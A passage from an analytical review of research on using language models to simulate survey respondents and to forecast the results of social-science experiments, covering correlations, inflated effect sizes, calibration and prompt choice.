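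"Correlation" can mislead because there are two ways to calculate it. One goes across people within a question and shows whether the agents' answers reflect who scores higher. The other goes across questions within a person and shows whether the agent's answers rise and fall with that person's. Suppose every agent answers three questions with 2, 4 and 6, while one person answered 1, 4 and 6 and another answered 3, 4 and 7. Both people correlate above 0.95 with their agents, even though the agents are identical and so cannot show which person scores higher on any question.

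Park and colleagues' headline correlations are within a person. Their November supplement also gives correlations across people, which are lower. For the Big Five traits with Opus 5.5, the correlation is 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For the games, it is 0.48 within a person and 0.11 across people.

### Nineteen new studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on material that was new to both the people and the models. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans, including on personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They put each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. In all, 1,784 people took part. Topics included attitudes to hiring algorithms,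 luxury goods and willingness to share misinformation.

They measured accuracy by dividing the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 on a 7-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the scores are not comparable with the GSS percentages above.

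| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Building twins from more than 500 of a person's answers, rather than from demographics alone, raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.20. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while twins built from the fuller data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the twins with fuller data put the two people in the right order.

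The twins' average answer was not very close to the people's either, differing by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The team estimated that surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people would give an equally good average.

The twins' correlation of 0.20 rose to at most 0.232 when the team tried other set-ups, including models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models are now a year or more old, and nobody has repeated the 19 studies with Opus 5.5. Still, the gap between this result and the 0.56 for personality is probably due at least as much to the task as to the model. A two-hour interview about someone's life reveals a lot about their personality, and a trait score averages eight or more items, which reduces noise. Many outcomes in the 19 studies were instead reactions to something new. The correlation of 0.11 in the games suggests that Park's interview-based agents also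 do poorly when the questions move away from what people talked about.

### Five distortions, and a second test of them

Peng and colleagues identified five ways their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues then looked for the same faults in their Opus 5.5 agents.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they were built from. The Opus agents did better. Those built from interviews or surveys agreed with their person on 70 to 73 percent of GSS answers and with the persona-free model on 64 to 67 percent. Their answers still varied less than people's, with a spread 83 to 87 percent as large.

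The second problem is stereotyping. The twins' answers were about twice as far from their humans' answers as from those of twins given only demographics (0.252 against 0.132 of the scale). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because people's answers vary from day to day and no prediction can match them exactly. To account for this, Park's team also looked at only the answers that participants gave both times. On those, agents built from either interviews or surveys agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, and agents built from both agreed with the person 7.6 points more often.

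Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, a pattern that Peng's team calls representation bias. For the Opus agents, the gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points when the agents were built from demographics and between 1.7 and 4.0 points when they were built from richer data. Participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, which may explain some of the gap.

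The fourth problem is ideological bias. Peng's twins were more trusting of other people than the humans they were built from, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. The Opus agents built from interviews and surveys showed no partisan lean. Most types of agent were again too trusting of people, but those built from interviews alone were slightly too distrustful.

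The last is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer questions with a correct answer perfectly, even when the people they were built from got them wrong. They also lacked some well-known human biases, unless the test was a famous one. For example, they showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model had memorized the classic result. Park's team measured hyper-rationality by how much more agents' choices in the games favoured whatever earned the most money than people's choices did. Interviews and surveys did not reduce it at all.

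Peng and colleagues conclude that twins sort people somewhat better than demographic personas do but fall well short of their promise, and they warn against "premature deployment". They point to start-ups that already sell simulated respondents, including Simile, which grew out of Park's study and raised $100 million. They treat the five distortions as problems to fix, and they published their data so that others can test new methods against the same people.

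### The five experiments

Twins that don't reliably reflect differences between people might still help to forecast an average effect, since individual errors can cancel. Park and colleagues tested this with five published experiments. They randomly assigned each participant to a condition and assigned that participant's agent to the same condition.

- Blame: participants read that a nursing-home employee had switched patients' medicines, on purpose or by accident, and then chose a task. The outcome was how many chose to assign blame or punishment.
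- Fairness: they predicted how upset they would be to miss a bonus because of a coin flip or because of another person's choice.
- Peacemaking: they recalled a conflict between friends in which they had or hadn't intervened, and rated how much good intervening did.
- Dehumanization: they said whether they would harm a stranger for money. The text called him just "a man" or gave his name and personality.
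- Power: they imagined being a typist who did or didn't depend on a client, and decided whether to offer a free sample.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, first as the team published them in 2024 and then as the team corrected them in November 2026. All the agents were built using interviews.

| | People, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2024 | People, corrected | GPT-4o, corrected | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
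| Blame | 9.45 | 12.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 1.48 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.84 |
| Peacemaking | 0.90 | 2.98 | 0.90 | 2.99 | 4.70 |
| Dehumanization | 0.04 | 0.094 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Power | 0.33 | 2.97 | 0.33 | 2.97 | 1.73 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.98 | | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The 2024 correlation of 0.98 looked like near-perfect prediction, although the agents' effects were between 1.3 and 9 times too large. Almost all of it came from the first row. When four points lie close together and one lies far away, the correlation mostly records that the far point is far away on both measures. Without the blame experiment, the 2024 figures give a correlation of about 0.75 on four points. (This is a recalculation, not the team's own result.)

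The blame figure was also hard to believe. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, 9.45 would mean that about 99 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other assigned blame. The April revision, which used participants' second round of answers, still had 8.03. The corrected value, 0.41, means a difference of at most about 20 percentage points, and using it lowers the GPT-4o correlation to 0.68.

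The GPT-4o agents showed a significant effect in the same four experiments as people did, and none in the fifth, on dehumanization. Opus 5.5 has the higher correlation, but with five experiments the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99, so the difference is weak evidence about which model ranks effects better. An archive of 70 experiments allows a much firmer test.

It is clearer that the simulated effects are too large. The median ratio of simulated to human effects was 3.3 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Opus 5.5, even though Opus predicted individual answers better. The calibration slope, calculated from the corrected table, is about 0.15 for both. The effects are too large partly because simulated people in the same condition vary less than real ones. In the most extreme case, the power experiment with agents given only demographics, all 513 agents in one condition chose the same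 option and only 1 of 539 in the other did, which gives a d of 32.4.

Anybody who planned a study from the Opus effects would recruit far too few people. Those effects imply that 3 to 20 participants per condition would be enough, while the human effects imply 21 to 145. Both ranges exclude dehumanization, where the human effect was near zero.

The team also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own answers, including their responses in these experiments. Its median ratio was 1.0, but it predicted no effect for fairness. This kind of training also requires the human results that a forecast is supposed to replace.

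Park and colleagues have become more cautious about what their work shows. In January 2025, Stanford HAI presented it as proof that a personality can be "captured and brought to life inside an artificial mind". The April revision described agents that support "general-purpose simulation of individuals" and proposed using them to pilot experiments and refine survey questions. By November the title claimed only that rich self-reports "Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion", and the team wrote that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. This caution is more notable because three of them had by then co-founded Simile and a fourth held equity in it. They now say that anyone who needs accurate treatment magnitudes, subgroup effects or response distributions must first check that the simulation recovers those quantities.

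## How well do simulations predict the size of experimental effects?

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) used 70 experiments, compared with Park's five. These were survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well, so the collection includes many effects close to zero.

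### Seventy survey experiments

The team used GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. According to Bickley, they gave it descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and it estimated how those people would answer. They did this for a representative sample of imaginary Americans in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Unlike Park's digital twins, these respondents did not represent particular participants, so the study tests only predictions of averages.

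The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In the 2024 preprint of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the data released with the *Nature* version, whose archive differs slightly from the preprint's. They found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons between conditions for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

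GPT-4 might have achieved this by memorising published results. To check, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the model's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high. GPT-4 may still have been trained on reports of similar experiments, but drawing on those is a legitimate way to forecast. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also correlated strongly with the real effects.

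The team also asked people to forecast the same effects. The preprint described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, while the *Nature* version makes the weaker claim that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Pooling many people's forecasts sets a demanding standard because their errors partly cancel.

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and human experts predicted the relative sizes of effects about equally well in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so this ability appeared within one generation of models. In a second study, participants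 from a university's research pool made significantly more accurate forecasts when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot.

### Right order, wrong scale

GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. The preprint gives the typical (root mean square) errors in percentage points, before and after multiplying GPT-4's predictions by 0.56. The *Nature* version confirms that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, but these figures come from the preprint.

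| Forecast | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Human forecasters | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| The two combined | | 4.7 |

People's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-4's raw forecasts. GPT-4 was more accurate only after rescaling, which cut its error from 10.9 to 5.3. Multiplying its forecasts by a single number removed about three-quarters of the squared error (from about 119 to about 28), so most of the error came from the scale of the predictions.

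Rescaling also improved the human forecasts, but by less. Averaging the rescaled human and GPT-4 forecasts worked best, with an error of 4.7 points. This is higher than the roughly 4.0 points expected if the two sources' errors were unrelated, which suggests that people and GPT-4 tend to misjudge some of the same experiments.

The team needed the results of the human experiments to calculate the number 0.56. A forecaster predicting a new experiment has to use a number from earlier experiments, which might not suit the new one. Shao and colleagues tested this within the archive by correcting each study's predictions with a slope calculated only from the other studies, and the correction still worked well. It is harder to tell whether it works outside this archive, but the megastudies below help to show this.

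Other large replications also report distorted effect sizes. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. *The AI interviewer*, a study of language models as interviewers, reports that they recovered 76 percent of the main effects but that the effect sizes were inaccurate. Shao and colleagues add that many comparisons with no significant effect in people showed a significant effect in the simulation. This is a serious fault in a screening tool, because it will pass ideas that have no effect.

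Some systems inflate effects more than others. *LLMs in the Lab* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by having them generate whole datasets from the preregistrations of real trials, including one on mathematical reasoning and one on social judgement. All three got the direction of the effects right. Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data.

### Would it be better to predict no effect at all?

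Because most real effects are small, a forecaster who always says "zero" will often be nearly right. Shao and colleagues used that forecaster as a baseline. They calculated

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions ÷ mean squared error of always predicting zero)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no more accurate than the baseline of predicting no effect every time has a skill of 0. GPT-4's unscaled predictions had a skill of 0.10, despite their correlation of 0.81, and their typical error was only about 5 percent smaller than the baseline's. After rescaling, the skill was 0.66 and the typical error was about 42 percent smaller than the baseline's.

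Some algebra explains how a high correlation can go with so little skill. Let k be the typical size of the predictions divided by the typical size of the true effects. Then

skill = 2rk − k²

This is exact if r measures agreement around zero, rather than around the two averages as an ordinary correlation does. Skill is highest when k equals r, where it reaches r², or 0.66 for r = 0.81, which is what rescaling achieved. Skill then falls as the predictions get larger, and once they are more than 2r times the size of the true effects, predicting zero is more accurate. A skill of 0.10 corresponds to predictions about 1.56 times too large. At 1.7 times, GPT-4's predictions would have been less accurate than predicting zero, even though they would have ranked the effects in the same order.

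Shao and colleagues also counted how many predictions were close enough to the human results to be useful. They treated a prediction as equivalent to the human result if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4's predictions met this standard in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero met it in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. Rescaling GPT-4's predictions raised its total to 76.

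A count of successful matches can be very misleading. If the human effect is close to zero and precisely measured, a simulation can match it by not responding to the treatment. The 16 comparisons on which GPT-4 passed and a forecast of zero effect failed are more informative. A simulation with the same amount of random noise but no response to treatment would be expected to produce only 1.58 such cases. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the content of the experiments, even though its raw predictions were rarely better than a constant.

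The same caution applies to agreement about statistical significance. The human effect wasn't significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so always predicting "not significant" would match the human result 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 matched it in 91 comparisons (58 percent) or 110 (71 percent), depending on how Shao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of its predictions.

The precision of human experiments limits how strictly simulations can be tested. When Shao and colleagues narrowed the permitted difference between predicted and human effects to 0.1 standard deviations, 63 percent of the human results were too imprecise for any independent prediction to pass. They calculated that a two-group experiment needs more than about 540 participants per group to confirm a match that close, while 136 per group are enough at 0.2 standard deviations.

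### Choosing among similar interventions

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, so it resembles choosing among messages for a vaccination campaign more closely than a collection of separate experiments does. Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower in these studies than in the main archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

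Correlations may fall in a megastudy even if the model's predictions are no worse. Suppose each prediction is the true effect plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then

r = s ÷ √(s² + 5²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects. Across experiments on very different subjects, s might be 10 points, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If twenty messages about the same vaccine have effects that differ by a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 0.37. An archive of varied experiments therefore makes the model look better at choosing between similar messages than it is.

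The calibration slope also falls in this example, from 0.80 to 0.14, because error makes up a larger share of the differences between predictions. Someone who multiplied the megastudy predictions by a slope from the varied archive would still greatly overestimate how much the best message stands out. The example is invented, but it is a reason to be wary of applying the 0.56 to a new setting.

A weak ranking is still useful if it costs almost nothing to produce. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of twenty messages will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.7 points in this example. Choosing the message with the highest prediction would gain 0.37 times as much, which is on average about 1.4 points more than a random choice. A campaign could gain more by using the simulation to select five candidates and testing those on people.

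Ranking messages by their predicted effect can also help people do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to lower people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set. That person needs only the ranking, so the model can be misused this way even though it overestimates the size of the effects.

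### Field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they donate, enrol in health insurance or find a job, whereas survey experiments measure what people say just after reading something. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 276 papers reporting field experiments, published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. The model was correct 78 percent of the time, under a narrow definition of "correct".

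Another model, Claude 3 Opus, extracted each experiment's design and conclusions from the paper. For every conclusion, it wrote two false alternatives, one reversing the direction and one stating that there was no relationship. If a paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. GPT read the description of the experiment and chose one of the three, without any simulated participants. Chen and colleagues also removed the numbers from 86 of the 1,261 conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". The 78 percent result therefore covers only the direction of effects, not their size.

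Guessing at random would give 33 percent, which is probably too low a baseline. The description included the experiment's aim, and researchers mostly test what they expect to work, so a guesser who always assumed that the programme achieved its aim might do quite well. Many of the papers may also have been in GPT's training data.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT each question several times. It was right almost every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18 percent. Asking again therefore does little to expose an error, because the model will usually repeat it. GPT performed worst on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A government might be reluctant to experiment on people in these areas and be tempted to use simulations instead.

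### Who responds most to the treatment?

A campaign that can show different messages to different people needs to know how each message's effect varies between groups, which statisticians call an interaction between treatment and subgroup. A simulation can predict effects well within every group and still get these interactions wrong.

Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 6 and 10 points among Democrats and by 4, 5 and 9 points among Republicans. A simulation predicts 3, 6 and 10 for both parties. Its predictions correlate above 0.95 with the real effects within each party, but they don't show that the first message works twice as well on Republicans. A campaign could use the simulation to choose one message for everybody, but not to decide which party to target with each message.

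Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, though Bickley notes somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. Accuracy within each group doesn't establish that GPT-4 could predict which group would respond more. GPT-4 did less well on interactions in Cui, Li and Zhou's replications, recovering 47 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of main effects.

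Some of that gap probably comes from the human data. Researchers estimate an interaction by subtracting one group's effect from another's. If the two groups are equally large, each group's effect comes from half the sample, so its estimate has twice the variance of the overall effect's. The difference between the two estimates has four times that of the overall effect, and so twice the standard error. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, a reasonable guess in many studies, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching the main effect's ratio takes 16 times as many participants. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2018 article by the statistician Andrew Gelman that makes this point. Many published interactions are therefore too noisy to test any prediction well.

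In their own experiment, Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, to re-create two studies in which researchers told people how many of their fellow citizens support action on climate change. Many people underestimate this support, so those who underestimate it most would be expected to change most. The simulation reproduced this pattern for people's beliefs about what others think. In the first study, for each standard deviation by which someone's initial estimate was higher, the effect on these beliefs was smaller by 0.162 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.182 among the participants. In the second study, the figures were 0.096 and 0.081.

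The simulation matched human results less well for what people intended to do. In the second study, which covered 11 countries, the simulated message had more influence on willingness to discuss climate change among those who had underestimated support most. The human estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An organisation that used the simulation to decide whom to contact would have chosen the biggest underestimators, although the human data gave no sign that they were the most likely to start talking. The model could reproduce the larger corrections among people who had underestimated support more, but this result follows almost by arithmetic, because they had more to correct, and it is of limited use in deciding whom to target.

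### Has the inflation shrunk in newer models?

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and several teams tested newer models in 2026. The results depend on whether the models simulated participants or forecast the effects directly.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, ran 10 models through 12 classic studies, with 6,588 simulated participants per agent setup. They measured agreement on effect sizes with a concordance correlation, which lowers the ordinary correlation if the predictions have the wrong average or spread. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than unrelated numbers. GPT-5 Nano scored highest, at 0.292, when instructed to play a participant in a psychology study. Giving it a detailed backstory instead raised its agreement with people on whether effects exist and in which direction, but lowered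 its score on effect size to 0.206.

Most of these models were small and cheap, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would perform. The reference values are also questionable, because Liu and colleagues compared the agents with the original published effects, which are sometimes much larger than later research supports. In the classic experiment on framing, people prefer a sure option when the choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. The original effect was 1.05 in standardized units and a later estimate was 0.31, so a simulation that produced 0.31 would be marked as greatly underestimating the effect.

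A recent test on survey messages avoids that problem because it uses a large modern experiment with small effects. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated 400 respondents for each of four news-style messages, on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The table shows its results for personas with demographic details alongside Shao and colleagues' results for the two climate studies. All effects are in standard deviations of the human control group's answers, so differences in how much the simulated people's answers vary can't distort the comparison.

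| Treatment and outcome | Model | Human effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| News messages, opinions on the same topic | Qwen | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| News messages, opinions on the same topic | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Climate support, intention to speak out (US) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Climate support, intention to discuss (11 countries) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Climate support, beliefs about what others think (US) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.351 | 0.065 |

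With the open models Qwen and Gemma, the simulated effects of the news messages were four to six times too large. Qwen still got the pattern of effects across messages and topics largely right, with a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4's predictions were similarly good on the order of effects and poor on their size. A more elaborate way of building personas reduced the excess, but the effects remained several times too large with every method and model.

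Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't inflate the effects on intentions. Shao and colleagues could rule out an overestimate of more than 0.08 standard deviations in either study. However, the human effects were so close to zero that a model that showed no response would also have passed this test. The last row is more informative because telling Americans that 79 percent of their compatriots want people to try to fight global warming changed their beliefs about others considerably. The simulated change was less than a fifth as large. All five models that answered this question underestimated the change, and at least one got the direction wrong. Halving Sonnet's predictions, as one might do after reading about GPT-4, would have made this error worse.

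The strongest models did badly in a test by Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulate participants in experiments from psychology and management journals, and compared 25 effects from eight studies. The average error was between 1.25 and 3.90 in Cohen's d. A smaller base model had an error of 0.80, so greater general ability did not bring greater accuracy here. (The team's own model, trained on human data, had an error of 0.22.)

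Low variation among simulated people inflates d even when the raw difference is right, so errors of this size don't mean the simulated averages were equally far off. The table above is the better guide to how many points a message will add, while Ye and colleagues' result is a direct reason for caution about using a simulated d in a sample-size calculation.

Newer models did much better when asked directly to forecast the effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models without internet access the registered plans for economists' studies and asked for a numerical forecast of each effect. Nearly all the studies were randomized experiments. Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results first appeared after that model's reported cutoff date. This left 1,459 effects from 36 papers, of which 862, from 21 papers, were recent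 enough to test the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. On the skill measure above, calculated from Vivalt's mean squared errors, Astra scored 0.47 without any rescaling, and GPT-5.1, the oldest model in the test, scored 0.25 on the same effects. The calibration slopes were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Astra, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, so a forecast of 10 points from one of these models should be cut to about 9. A 10-point forecast from GPT-4's simulated respondents should have been cut to 5.6.

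The forecasts also included a useful measure of uncertainty. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and errors were generally larger where the range was wider. The confidence interval around a simulated effect does not provide a comparable measure of uncertainty about the experimental result.

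Vivalt's selection of studies may make the models look more accurate than they are. The test included only results that closely matched a registered plan and could be put on a common scale. Studies with longer plans were more likely to qualify, and they also tended to be easier to forecast. The experiments also differ from those in the *Nature* archive, so the improvement in slope from 0.56 to nearly 0.9 can't be attributed entirely to better models or entirely to asking for the effects directly. To separate the two, someone would need to have one model both simulate participants and forecast the effects directly for the same set of new experiments. Until then, a user who needs only the size of an average effect has better evidence for asking a 2026 model to forecast it than for having the model simulate the participants.

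## Do more realistic answers give more accurate effects?

A simulated effect is accurate when the errors in the treated and control averages cancel. If the simulated mean in each group equals the true mean plus a bias, then

error in the effect = bias in the treated group − bias in the control group

If the true average is 50 in the control group and 53 in the treated group, the true effect is 3 points. A simulation that gives 40 and 43 is 10 points too low in both groups but gets the effect exactly right. A simulation that gives 49 and 55 is only 1 point too low in the control group and 2 points too high in the treated group, but it doubles the effect to 6 points.

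Realistic averages limit how wrong an estimated effect can be, but rarely tightly enough to be useful. If the simulated averages for the control and treatment groups are both within m points of the truth, the estimated effect is within 2m points. To guarantee that an estimate of a 2-point effect is off by at most half a point, both averages would have to be within a quarter of a point. Also, an ordinary survey can check only the control group's average, because its respondents haven't received the intervention.

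Reducing the biases can even make the effects worse, if the biases in the two groups stop moving together. Take many interventions, and suppose that the biases have the same average and the same standard deviation, s, in both groups. If the correlation between the two groups' biases is c, the typical error in the effects is

s × √(2 × (1 − c))

If the biases in two conditions are typically 10 points and have a correlation of 0.98, the typical error in the estimated effect is 2 points. If a better prompt halves the biases to 5 points but lowers their correlation to 0.8, the typical error rises to about 3.2 points.

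A bias cancels out when it affects both groups equally, as when a model makes everybody slightly too worried about the climate. But the intervention text appears in only one group's prompts, and it can introduce its own bias. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, gave simulated Americans one of two leading statements about immigration. They then asked about traits such as race, citizenship and political party, which one sentence wouldn't change in a real person. With most models, the mix of answers depended on the statement. The two groups no longer consisted of the same kinds of people, so the statement's persuasive effect wasn't the only cause of the difference between them.

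### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Measuring how much this matters in practice requires human data on both answers and effects. Li and Ji used data from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. Some interventions gave reasons, such as the scientific consensus on climate change. Some described social norms, and others asked people to imagine something, such as by writing a letter to someone in a future generation.

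Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page. The interventions had small effects, raising belief by at most 2.3 points and policy support by at most 2.6. None increased tree planting, and several seemed to reduce it.

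Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate all 59,508 participants from the profiles described earlier. They converted the tree-planting task to a 100-point scale. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression and a LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, to the same profile facts. The table gives the average error in individual answers and in effects.

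| | Error in answers (points) | Error in effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models matched people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, even though only the regressions used participants' answers. But the language models' errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors.

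An earlier version of the paper, *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, has slightly different totals but gives more detail on each outcome. All three models' average belief figures across countries were within 0.7 points of the human average, so anyone who checked only those averages would have trusted the simulation. Yet GPT's estimates of the effects on belief were off by 12.5 points on average, several times the largest effect any intervention had on people.

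### How would a forecast of "no effect" have scored?

The regressions' lower error is less impressive than it looks, because they did not have to predict an intervention's effect without data on its results. Li and Ji write in their methods section that they fitted a separate regression for each condition, so the regressions for treated people used treated people's real answers. A note to one of their tables instead describes regressions fitted to all conditions together. Unless those included the condition as a predictor, they would have predicted almost no effect. Either way, the regressions' predicted effects would have been small, like the real ones.

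Predicting no effect at all, the baseline that Shao and colleagues used for GPT-4, would probably have done about as well. Its error can be estimated from the size of the experiment. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, there were on average 80 people per condition in each country. Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs*, report how much people's answers varied in the same project. The standard deviation was 24.7 points for belief, 19.8 for policy support and 3.43 pages, or about 43 points, for tree planting. The average distance between a measured effect and the true one, from chance alone, is about

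0.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ 80)

This comes to 3.1 points for belief, 2.5 for policy support and 5.4 for tree planting, an average of 3.7. Many countries had fewer than 80 people per condition, which raises the average above 4. The true effects were small enough to add little to this, so a forecast of no effect would have been off by between 4 and 5 points.

The regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4 is therefore about as low as the noise in the human data allows, but it doesn't show that they can predict effects. The language models did much worse than a prediction of no effect would have. Noise explains little of their error. The squares of unrelated errors add up, so removing 4 points of noise from an error of 9 still leaves about 8.

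### Choosing the most realistic prompt

Researchers often improve a simulation by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose answers look most like people's. Li and Ji tested this by comparing five prompting methods on 5,093 people from the control group. They then ran the two best methods on everybody.

Few-shot prompting gives the model examples, which here were six real participants and their answers. These participants had similar demographics to the simulated person and came from the same country and condition. The other method follows value-belief-norm theory, which holds that people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, and that those beliefs make them feel obliged to act. The model first inferred the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation from the profile, then answered the questions with those inferences added to the prompt.

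Few-shot prompting matched people's answers best and raised the rank correlation between simulated and real country averages from about 0.39 to 0.65. But it made the simulated effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the earlier version of the paper, few-shot prompting raised Claude's error for tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7.

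The value-belief-norm prompt reduced the average error in the effects by 34 to 41 percent. With GPT, the error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but hardly changed for tree planting (8.4 to 8.7). The few-shot prompt gave the most realistic answers, so a researcher who chose a prompt by realism alone would have rejected the value-belief-norm prompt.

The few-shot result is strange because the examples for a treated person came from people who had received the same intervention. Averaging the examples' answers would probably have come close to the real effect. The prompts contained useful evidence about the effect, but the models' answers still moved away from it. This test was easier than a real forecast, where there would be no answers from treated people to put in the prompt.

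The errors of 3.9 and 3.5 points in the value-belief-norm result are close to what a forecast of no effect would have scored. The prompt improved GPT's estimates by bringing them down towards the small human effects, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made the model better at distinguishing strong interventions from weak ones.

How closely the answers matched was a poor basis for choosing a prompt, partly because the prompt had so little effect on it. Li and Ji found that the outcome being asked about accounted for 93 to 95 percent of the variation in answer errors, and the choice of prompt for less than 1 percent. The prompt mattered much more for errors in the effects, where the prompt and its interaction with the outcome together accounted for 24 to 65 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

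### Countries, groups and two more experiments

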